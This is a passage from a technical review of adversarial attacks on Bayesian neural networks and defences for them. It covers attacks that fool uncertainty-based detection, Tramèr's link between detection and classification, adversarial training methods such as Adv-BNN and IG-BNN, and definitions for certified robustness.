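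When Feng and colleagues corrected these errors and repeated the test at radius 10/255, rejecting uncertain images left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, even under a 10-step attack that targeted only accuracy. Epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. Their transfer attack from the network without dropout reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector. They report selective accuracy instead of AUC, so their results can't be compared directly with the 0.728.

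### Attacking the label and the uncertainty together

According to Feng and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues were the first to attack a Bayesian model's accuracy and uncertainty at once. They targeted a Gaussian process (GP) classifier because a BNN's uncertainty changes too erratically with the input for their kind of optimisation. Getting low uncertainty as well as a confident wrong answer required little or no extra change to the input. The average change per feature rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for telling a 3 from an 8 and from 0.006 to 0.008 for spam emails, and stayed the same for telling a 1 from a 9.

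Grosse and colleagues transferred the adversarial examples made for the GP to BNNs and compared them with Carlini–Wagner examples made for an ordinary network. On the Carlini–Wagner examples, the BNNs' uncertainty was generally low for correct predictions and high for wrong ones, as intended. This pattern was reversed on the examples made for the GP, so the transfer made the BNNs' uncertainty estimates unreliable as well as their predictions.

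Feng and colleagues attack the BNN directly with a method they call PGD+:

1. Record the class that the BNN predicts for the original image, and run 40 steps of PGD to make the BNN abandon it.
2. Start from the resulting image and run another 40 steps that lower the total uncertainty, keeping every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of the *original* image.

The order of the stages matters because lowering uncertainty starting from the original image would probably make the BNN more confident in the correct class, whereas doing so after the first stage tends to make it more confident in the wrong one. PGD+ doesn't need the true label. Feng and colleagues found it stronger than both an 80-step attack on accuracy alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals.

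The table gives average selective accuracy at the standard radii. The MNIST and FashionMNIST networks use the small convolutional design, and the CIFAR-10 networks use ResNet-18. In the "noise" column, random noise replaces the attack.

| Dataset | Inference | Noise | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.95% | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 99.97% | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
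| MNIST | Mean-field VI | 99.98% | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
| MNIST | Function-space VI | 98.84% | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 98.76% | 76.22% | 47.73% | 41.30% |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 99.07% | 75.31% | 31.92% | 28.89% |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field VI | 98.86% | 62.03% | 30.68% | 24.92% |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space VI | 97.93% | 69.59% | 30.94% | 24.17% |
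| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 99.35% | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field VI | 99.36% | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space VI | 99.04% | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

Against PGD, every method except HMC on MNIST scored below 50%, the score of a random detector, even though PGD attacks only the label. In these cases, the BNN was typically more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. The second stage of PGD+ usually lowered the score further, especially for function-space VI on MNIST. It made no real difference for mean-field VI on CIFAR-10, and dropout on MNIST scored slightly higher under PGD+ than under PGD. For such networks, the lower of the two scores is the better estimate.

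The FGSM scores need a different baseline. Function-space VI still classified 42% of the FGSM-attacked MNIST images correctly, so even a random detector would have averaged about 71%. The measured 88.5% shows real detection, but only of FGSM, which is a much weaker attack than PGD.

HMC's score of 60% on MNIST is about 29% of the way from a random detector to a perfect one, which doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' conclusion that all the methods fail, with scores close to the minimum. The HMC network was also less confident in its errors, with an average cross-entropy loss under PGD+ of 4.5 on the inputs it kept, compared with 10 to 11 for the other three methods. These results are the clearest sign in their experiments that better inference might improve robustness, and they acknowledge that HMC did better than the approximate methods.

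HMC's advantage supports only tentative conclusions. HMC fell to 41% on FashionMNIST, below a random detector, and nobody tuned an attack to the HMC networks. The chains were short, so the advantage may be poor evidence about the exact posterior. The table also contains no ordinary network, so it cannot show whether averaging over a posterior detects attacks better than using the entropy of a single network's prediction.

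Feng and colleagues also suggest that function-space VI is the most robust of the approximate methods on ResNet-18. It led by 3 to 8 points against FGSM, but under PGD+ the three methods were within 0.4 points of each other.

### Hiding unfamiliar images

BNNs have a better record at recognising images that belong to none of the classes they were trained on. An attacker might want to disguise such an image so that the system accepts it. Any class the network assigns to the image is wrong, so the attacker only has to lower the network's uncertainty.

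Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. They paired MNIST with FashionMNIST, FashionMNIST with MNIST, and CIFAR-10 with SVHN. As before, a perfect detector would have an average selective accuracy of about 85%, and the worst would have about 15%.

| Familiar images | Inference | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
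| MNIST | HMC | 83.92% | 61.02% | 47.16% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.88% | 55.22% | 20.01% |
| MNIST | Mean-field VI | 83.92% | 48.21% | 18.03% |
| MNIST | Function-space VI | 84.10% | 60.00% | 15.45% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 77.57% | 61.90% | 45.14% |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.14% | 40.52% | 21.40% |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field VI | 75.26% | 46.54% | 16.81% |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space VI | 76.75% | 28.94% | 15.15% |
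| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.51% | 75.31% | 15.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field VI | 79.16% | 72.97% | 15.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space VI | 80.54% | 78.15% | 15.24% |

Without an attack, all four methods were nearly perfect at telling digits from clothing. Under PGD, the three approximate methods rejected almost all the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. HMC again did better, but was still slightly worse than a random detector.

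Function-space VI, which is designed for this task, had the best scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without an attack, but under PGD it had the worst possible score on all three datasets. The high uncertainty it learns at its context points evidently does not extend to every image the attacker can produce.

Arce and colleagues confirmed the weakness in 2025 for BNNs trained with VI, using MNIST digits as the familiar data and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, as the unfamiliar data. They altered the digits to push the BNN's predictions towards equal probability for every class, and the letters to push its predictions towards full probability for one class. Making the BNN uncertain about digits was easier than making it confident about letters, but small changes to the inputs were enough to stop uncertainty from separating the two groups. Accuracy among the accepted inputs also fell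 sharply at every uncertainty threshold.

Other types of model have the same problem. Feng and colleagues cite successful attacks on the detection of unfamiliar inputs in ordinary networks (2019), networks that output a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities (2021), and deep ensembles and Gaussian processes (2022).

### Corrupting confidence without changing any answer

An attacker can also make uncertainty estimates useless without changing any prediction. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) lowers the model's confidence in its correct predictions and raises it in its wrong ones. A lender that approves only the loans predicted with the highest confidence to be repaid would then approve many that the model got wrong, and monitoring the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack.

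Their attack, ACE, takes one step. With $\kappa(x)$ now standing for the model's confidence in its predicted class, it computes

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if the prediction is correct} \\ x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the step changes the predicted class, the attacker halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. The attack can work with very small changes because no image has to cross a decision boundary. Its main drawback is that the attacker must know the true labels or have another model to supply them.

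Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on ImageNet. They accepted the model's most confident predictions first and averaged the error rate among accepted inputs over all shares of inputs accepted. If confidence were random, this average would equal the model's overall error rate. In the tests below, the attacker saw only the target's predicted labels and took the gradients from ten separate ResNet-50 networks.

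| Model | Confidence measure | Overall error | Average error, no attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Class probability | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | Dropout entropy, 30 passes | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| VGG16 | Class probability | 26.5% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| VGG16 | Dropout entropy, 30 passes | 26.8% | 8.6% | 18.9% | 26.1% |

Dropout entropy was slightly more robust than the class probability of a single network. But at the larger radius, its average error almost equalled the overall error, so it was no more useful than a random ranking. The perturbations were smaller than the nominal radius, averaging about 0.025 after the halving steps. Using 10 passes instead of 30 made no noticeable difference.

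When the attacker had full access to the dropout network, the most effective attack at larger radii switched dropout off and targeted the class probability of the single remaining network. This did more damage than attacking the dropout entropy. An attack on one dropout network also works on the average of all of them, probably because they share most of their weights.

Ensembles of separately trained networks were harder to attack. Attacks at radius 0.005 raised the average error of an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks from 6.4% to 27.9%, and that of a single ResNet-50 from 7.0% to 43.7%. Larger ensembles were more resistant, but all remained vulnerable.

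### What a working detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, given unlimited computing time, a detector that is robust to perturbations up to some radius can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to half that radius. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to flag an adversarial input, not classify it correctly.

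In the theorem, a detector is robust on an image $x$ at radius $\varepsilon$ if it classifies $x$ itself correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. For an input $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

1. If the detector gives $\hat{x}$ a label, output that label.
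2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any input $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that it accepts, and output the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

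$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \varepsilon$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ must also be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at radius $\varepsilon/2$ on every image where the detector is robust at radius $\varepsilon$. The argument resembles a result in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$, so it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

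The theorem lets us compare detection claims with results on classification, which have been tested much more thoroughly. For example, a report that a BNN without adversarial training achieved 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 would imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. When Tramèr wrote, the best adversarially trained classifier without extra data reached about 79% at that smaller radius. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one.

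Feinman and colleagues' detector is among the 12, though its claim was less extreme than most. Its results on CIFAR-10 imply at least 43% robust accuracy with rejection at a Euclidean distance of 2.7, while the best classifier had 36% robust accuracy at half that distance. For one detector on MNIST, the corresponding figures were 99% and 72%.

A result that looks suspicious under this test may still be correct. The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so nobody can run the robust classifier in practice. Unlimited computation at test time might make robust classification much easier, and a good detector would then be less surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computation, and the construction needs no additional data. The argument is weaker for certified defences, since unlimited computation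 would clearly help with certification. The proof also requires the distance between inputs to be a metric, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image.

The test must also report error rates. Tramèr bounds the share of failures by adding the detector's false-positive rate, its false-negative rate and the classifier's ordinary error. An AUC such as Smith and Gal's gives no useful bound, and neither does an average entropy. Recent work still reports such averages. *AEGIS* (2026) presents a classifier that outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, and reports an entropy of 0.23 on clean images and higher values under attacks that include FGSM and PGD. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical detector that uses uncertainty, and reports a detection score against the basic iterative method that rises from 0.196 at the smallest of eight radii to 1.000 at the three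 largest. Tramèr's definition is stricter because the detector must reject or correctly classify *every* input within the radius, including one that an attacker has chosen for its low uncertainty.

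## Adversarial training of Bayesian networks

BNNs trained on clean images are about as easy to attack as ordinary networks, so several groups have also trained them adversarially. The results are evidence that the posterior helps only if these BNNs are more robust than an ordinary network with the same training, under an attack that suits both models.

### A worst case inside the variational objective

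Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, put the attacker inside mean-field VI. Ordinary VI minimises a KL term plus the average loss on the training images. Their method, Adv-BNN, uses the loss on the worst version of each image within the radius:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid \theta) \,\|\, p(w)] + \sum_i \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \eta_i, w)\big]$$

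The attacker has to find one change $\eta_i$ per image that works against the whole distribution $q$. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run PGD on a batch of images, drawing new weights from $q$ at every step of the attack.
2. Keep the attacked images fixed and draw another set of weights.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the attacked images and add the KL term, multiplied by $\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $0 < \alpha \le 1$.
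4. Backpropagate to the mean and standard deviation of each weight.

Liu and colleagues introduced $\alpha$ because the full KL term can be too strong for a large network or a small dataset. Choosing $\alpha < 1$ is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, each image counts ten times, so the target would differ from the standard posterior even without an attacker.

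Liu and colleagues start from a first-order approximation. At a small radius $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is roughly $\ell + \varepsilon \|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$, so adversarial training penalizes steep losses. This flattens the loss around training images, but on CIFAR-10 the loss remains steep around test images. They hoped that random weights would extend the flatness to new images, but did not prove that they would.

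They tested the method on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet-143. STL-10 has larger images than CIFAR-10 but only 5,000 for training, and ImageNet-143 is a subset of ImageNet with 18,073 training images. The table gives accuracy under PGD attack for networks of the same design.

| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary network, adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 58.3% | 68.7% |
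| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| STL-10 | 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

Adv-BNN was slightly less accurate on clean images but much more accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 14 percentage points higher at a radius of 0.035, which is slightly larger than the usual 8/255 when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

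Liu and colleagues also trained BNNs on clean images and found that the posterior alone gave no protection. Adversarial images made for an ordinary undefended network did about 85% as much damage to such a BNN as images made for the BNN itself. Images made for the BNN transferred to the ordinary network about as well.

### Averaging the gradients

Each PGD step in these tests followed the gradient of one randomly drawn network. Liu and colleagues expected the noise to cancel over many steps, and found that raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 hardly changed the accuracy. But PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient, and averaging signs can give a different direction from averaging gradients. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel is +9 in 10% of the networks and −0.5 in the other 90%. The average is +0.45, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value, but an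 attack that follows one network at a time lowers it in nine steps out of ten, however many steps it takes.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, attacked the network that Liu and colleagues had released, using 150 steps and averaging the gradient over many weight samples at each step. The comment covers only STL-10 because the published code for the other two datasets had problems. Zimmermann also retuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network to get a stronger baseline. The last row shows results for an Adv-BNN that Zimmermann trained on adversarial images made with the averaged gradient.

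| Training | Clean | 0.035, one network per step | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one network per step | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged attack in training | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The ordinary network has no random weights, so both attacks are the same for it. Adv-BNN had led by 10.2 points at radius 0.035. The averaged attack cut that lead by 7.3 points, and the better baseline then put Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At radius 0.07, Adv-BNN was 2.2 points behind.

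Retuning made the baseline more robust but lowered its clean accuracy from 63.2% to 53.9%. Adv-BNN matched the retuned baseline's robust accuracy at radius 0.035, and its clean accuracy was 6 points higher, so the comparison is less damaging to Adv-BNN than it would be on robust accuracy alone.

Training with the averaged attack restored a small lead of 0.6 points at radius 0.035 and 2.6 points at 0.07. If Zimmermann used all 8,000 test images, the smaller lead is within sampling error. The larger one is not, but Zimmermann thinks the choice of hyperparameters could explain it. The weaker attack, which follows one network per step, overstated the robustness of the network in the last row. It left 31.2% accuracy at radius 0.07, more than twice the true figure.

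In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) later ran an averaged attack on Adv-BNN for CIFAR-10 too. Adv-BNN's lead over the original baseline shrank from 14.3 to 6.6 points at radius 0.035, and at 0.07 it fell 2.2 points behind. On STL-10 they measured 31.4% and 9.1%, close to Zimmermann's figures.

Even these attacks average the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when they should target the loss of the averaged prediction. The average loss is appropriate for training, because it is part of the variational objective, but it is too weak a test of the finished BNN, so the remaining figures for Adv-BNN may still be too high. Feng and colleagues add that any remaining robustness may come entirely from the adversarial training. They also note that Uchendu and colleagues trained BNNs directly on adversarial examples in 2021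 and saw only small improvements.

### Pushing the sampled networks apart

Doan and colleagues blame Adv-BNN's limited gains on mean-field VI, whose samples all lie around one solution and tend to share its weaknesses. They call this mode collapse. Their method, IG-BNN, instead trains $n$ separate networks in parallel with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which updates network $i$ by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \rho \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[ k(w_j, w_i)\, \nabla_{w_j} \ell(w_j) - \frac{\gamma}{n} \nabla_{w_j} k(w_j, w_i) \Big]$$

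Here $\rho$ is the step size, $\ell$ is the loss on adversarial examples, and the kernel $k$ is close to 1 for networks with similar weights and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term lowers the loss, with similar networks sharing their gradients. The second pushes similar networks apart, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly.

They also add a penalty based on information gain, which is the epistemic uncertainty $\mathcal{I}(y; w)$ under another name. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $\tilde{x}$, the loss becomes

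$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[-\log p(y \mid \tilde{x}, w)\big] + \lambda\, \big|\mathcal{I}(x) - \mathcal{I}(\tilde{x})\big|$$

The idea is that a robust model should learn as much from an attacked image as from the original, since both contain the same information. If all $n$ networks became identical, the epistemic uncertainty of both images and the penalty would all be zero, so the method needs SVGD to keep the networks different. The penalty also makes attacks harder to detect from epistemic uncertainty, because it pushes attacked and clean images toward the same value.

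The paper's title refers to a bound on the gap between the risk on adversarial examples, $R_{\text{adv}}$, and the risk on clean ones, $R$. Risk here is the probability of an error when the model draws its label at random from its predicted probabilities. Two labels drawn for $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ differ with probability $1 - \sum_c p(c \mid x, w)\, p(c \mid \tilde{x}, w)$, and Jensen's inequality turns this into

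$$|R_{\text{adv}} - R| \le 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_w \sum_c p(c \mid x, w) \log p(c \mid \tilde{x}, w) - \lambda\, \big|\mathcal{I}(x) - \mathcal{I}(\tilde{x})\big|\Big)\Big]$$

Doan and colleagues state this bound for every $\lambda \ge 0$. But the penalty can only make the exponential smaller and the bound looser, so the bound is tightest at $\lambda = 0$, where information gain has no effect. The proposition therefore does not justify adding the penalty.

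The bound is also loose for uncertain predictions. If a model predicts 90/10 for a clean image and the attack doesn't change the prediction, the risks are equal but the bound is 0.28. The bound also covers only the $\tilde{x}$ used to compute it, so a small value on images from one attack is little evidence of robustness to a stronger attack.

The measured gains were large. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with averaged loss gradients.

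| Dataset | Training | Clean | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network, adversarial training | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 64.2% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | IG-BNN | 83.6% | 75.5% | 50.2% | 16.9% |
| STL-10 | Ordinary network, adversarial training | 63.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 47.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
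| STL-10 | IG-BNN | 64.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

On STL-10 at radius 0.035, replacing mean-field VI with SVGD raised accuracy from 31.4% to 36.6%, and the penalty raised it to 48.2%. The figures for the ordinary networks are identical to Liu and colleagues' figures, so this baseline did not include Zimmermann's retuning. Retuning would close only a small part of the gap, since Zimmermann's ordinary network reached 30.6%.

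The attack is a more serious concern. Averaging the losses weakens the attack mainly when the sampled networks disagree, and SVGD is designed to make them disagree. The test therefore likely overstates the robustness of IG-BNN more than that of Adv-BNN.

Another experiment suggests the same conclusion. Doan and colleagues made adversarial images at radius 0.015 against one of the $n$ networks at a time. The images reduced the targeted network's accuracy to 0%, while the other networks still classified them well, which Doan and colleagues present as evidence of useful diversity. But if the 0% covers the whole test set, each network is far more fragile than an ordinary adversarially trained one, which kept 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that radius. IG-BNN's robustness would then depend on attackers failing to find a single change that fools most of the networks at once, and a weak attack could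 easily miss such changes.

Doan and colleagues checked for masked gradients with Square, an attack that uses random search. On CIFAR-10, Square left 78.9% accuracy at radius 0.035, while PGD left 50.2%. This is only weak evidence against masking, because Square barely worked. Even at radius 0.07, it left 63.2% accuracy, while PGD left 16.9%.

### A distribution over the attacker's data

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, are uncertain about the attacker as well as the weights. They object that adversarial training prepares a network for one worst case within preset limits, and that robustness may collapse when a stronger attacker appears. They therefore put a distribution over the altered dataset $\tilde{D}$. With $L$ the loss, $c$ the cost of altering the data and $\beta$ its weight, the learner and the attacker draw from

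$$p(w \mid \tilde{D}) \propto e^{-L(\tilde{D}; w)}\, p(w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(\tilde{D} \mid w, D) \propto e^{L(\tilde{D}; w) - \beta c(\tilde{D}, D)}$$

The algorithm samples from the two conditional distributions in turn, a procedure called Gibbs sampling. Normally, this produces samples from the joint distribution they both belong to.

In the published NIPS reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), one reviewer asked what that joint distribution is. Another noted that in the plots the method did not do much better than the benchmarks, and did slightly worse at small radii. The experiments used FashionMNIST and traffic signs.

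Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, prove that no such joint distribution exists. To match the learner's conditional, it would need the form $e^{-L(\tilde{D}; w)}\, p(w)\, g(\tilde{D}, D)$, where $g$ does not depend on $w$. For fixed weights, the factor $e^{-L(\tilde{D}; w)}$ makes high-loss datasets less probable, but the attacker's conditional makes them more probable. To match both conditionals, $g$ would have to contain $e^{2L(\tilde{D}; w)}$, which depends on $w$.

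The two conditionals could still agree if the loss were the sum of a function of the data and a function of the weights. Changing the data would then shift every network's loss by the same amount, so the network could learn nothing from the data. The proof therefore holds for any useful model. The sampler's samples do not come from a posterior, but they may still be robust networks. Arce and colleagues make no claim about whether they are.

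### Which posterior does the training approximate?

Feng and colleagues raise a broader objection to Adv-BNN and IG-BNN. Minimising the usual VI objective brings $q$ closer to the posterior because the term it leaves out, $\log p(D)$, stays fixed. In Adv-BNN, the attacker generates a new dataset $\tilde{D}$ in response to the current $q$, so $\log p(\tilde{D})$ changes during training, and a lower objective need not mean that $q$ is closer to any posterior. Feng and colleagues conclude that the result no longer approximates the original model's posterior, and they call for a more principled way to defend BNNs. They object to training with certified bounds for the same reason.

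A distribution over weights can be useful without being a posterior, so the objection doesn't imply that the networks are fragile. But arguments about the exact posterior no longer apply to them. For example, the cancellation theorem requires every training input to lie on a flat subspace, and adversarial examples generally lie off it.

### The attacker as a noisy channel

Arce and colleagues address this kind of problem by changing the model rather than the data. They model the attacker as a channel, a distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ over the corrupted inputs $x'$ that a clean input $x$ could become. The channel depends on the weights $w$ because the attacker may know them.

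For training, they assume that each label $y_i$ arises from an unobserved corrupted version of $x_i$. Averaging over the corrupted versions gives the likelihood of one label, and Bayes' theorem gives what they call the robust posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, w)}\big[p(y_i \mid x'_i, w)\big]$$

The dataset $D$ is now the original one, and the attacker is part of the likelihood. VI would require the logarithm of each expectation, which is hard to estimate without bias. Arce and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside, which leaves a simpler objective to minimise:

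$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)] + \mathbb{E}_{q} \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, w)}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x'_i, w)\big]$$

Each training step samples weights, samples an attack on the network with those weights, and takes a gradient step to reduce the loss. The method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the attack is always the input within the allowed radius that maximizes the loss, the prior is flat, and only the most probable weights are kept.

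In this approach, the attacker responds to one network at a time, so the attack is a fixed function of the weights and the target does not change during training. This removes the difficulty that Feng and colleagues describe, but the posterior being approximated is that of a different model. Adv-BNN is not a special case of this approach, because its attacker responds to the whole distribution $q$.

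However, a worst-case attacker doesn't fit this model, because the channel may depend on $x$ and $w$ but not on the label, and the attacker uses the label to decide how to perturb the input. Suppose that the probability of class 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 within the radius. In the worst case, label 1 has a likelihood of 0.4 and label 0 has a likelihood of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the two add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The formula still defines a distribution over weights, but that distribution is not the posterior of a probability model for the labels. The channel that Arce and colleagues train as a neural network also takes the label as an input.

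They propose a second defence that works at test time. It assumes that the label depends on the clean input, trains the BNN normally, and infers which clean input could have produced the corrupted one. With $S$ sampled networks and the training images standing in for all possible clean inputs, the prediction is

$$p(y \mid x', D) \approx \frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{i} p(y \mid x_i, w_s)\, p(x' \mid x_i, w_s)}{\sum_{s}\sum_{i} p(x' \mid x_i, w_s)}$$

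Training images that could easily have turned into $x'$ get the most weight. If the channel only adds Gaussian noise, these are the images nearest to $x'$. This "online" version also gives more weight to networks that better explain the corrupted input, while a simpler "offline" version weights all networks equally. With five networks and 100 training images, prediction for one MNIST image took 2,470 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 for the standard BNN.

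### Tests on digits and regression

Arce and colleagues tested small convolutional BNNs on MNIST. They limited the change to each image to a Euclidean length of 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. The "mixed" channel in the table adds plain noise 40% of the time and otherwise takes one gradient step on one of three losses and then adds noise.

| Defence | Clean | One step | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ |
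|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training, half clean images | 87% | 44% | 14% | 60% |
| One-step attack plus noise, half clean images | 96% | 81% | 67% | 84% |
| Mixed channel | 97% | 86% | 70% | 87% |
| Learned channel, half clean images | 96% | 81% | 60% | 83% |
| Online defence at test time | 89% | 83% | 81% | 84% |

The networks in the second and third rows were both trained on clean images and one-step attacks, and differ mainly in the noise added after the attack. Arce and colleagues credit their probabilistic formulation for the rise from 14% to 67%, but the baseline is weak. Standard adversarial training uses many-step PGD, which produces stronger examples. The one-step baseline lost 9 points on clean images and gained little under attack. The noise may simply stop the network from adapting to the single point that a one-step attack returns.

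Every model in the table, including the one with adversarial training, is also a Bayesian neural network trained with variational inference. The experiment therefore compares ways of generating training attacks and can't show whether the posterior improves robustness.

PGD+ did much less damage than plain PGD because its second stage raises entropy in this paper. Feng and colleagues designed that stage to lower entropy, so the two sets of PGD+ results are not comparable. The test-time defence scored 81% under PGD, the best figure in the table, but that result is meaningful only if the attacker differentiated through the whole defence, including its search for a clean input.

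The regression tests used two-layer BNNs on three tabular datasets. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) on clean inputs and on inputs attacked with 50 steps of PGD.

| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD | California housing, clean | California housing, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
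| Mixed channel | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Learned channel | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Online defence at test time | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

On the wine and energy data, both channels kept errors low where the undefended BNN failed badly. On the housing data they barely helped. The mixed channel did worse than no defence under PGD, and the learned channel lowered the error under attack by 0.02 but raised the clean error from 0.20 to 0.33. Adversarial training made the errors under attack four times as large as with no defence, another sign that the baseline was poorly trained.

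### Against stronger ordinary networks

These comparisons did not include the best ordinary networks. Tramèr cites 79% for the best ordinary classifier without extra data on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, or 0.0157. IG-BNN scored 75.5% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.015, even though the attack on it was probably too weak, and Adv-BNN scored 64.2% under the same attack. The networks differ in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the posterior, but it gives no sign that Bayesian training achieves robustness that ordinary training cannot.

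IG-BNN averages several separately trained networks, so a better baseline would be an ensemble of ordinary networks with the same adversarial training. If both had the same design and number of networks, and the attacker raised the loss of the averaged prediction, any remaining difference in robustness would come from IG-BNN's repulsion between networks and its information-gain penalty.

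## Certified bounds on the robustness of Bayesian networks

An attack can show that a network is vulnerable at some input, but its failure is weak evidence of robustness because a better attack might have worked. Certification computes a bound that holds for every input within the radius, regardless of the attack. For an ordinary network, this means bounding one function over those inputs. A BNN's weights also vary, so the bounds are harder to compute and researchers must decide what to certify.

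### Two kinds of robustness

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two properties. Let $T$ be the set of inputs that an attacker can reach from a given image, and call a network safe if it classifies every input in $T$ correctly. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe:

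$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[f^w \text{ is correct for all } x \in T\big]$$

Decision robustness holds if the posterior predictive mean, the averaged prediction, gives the correct class the highest probability at every input in $T$.

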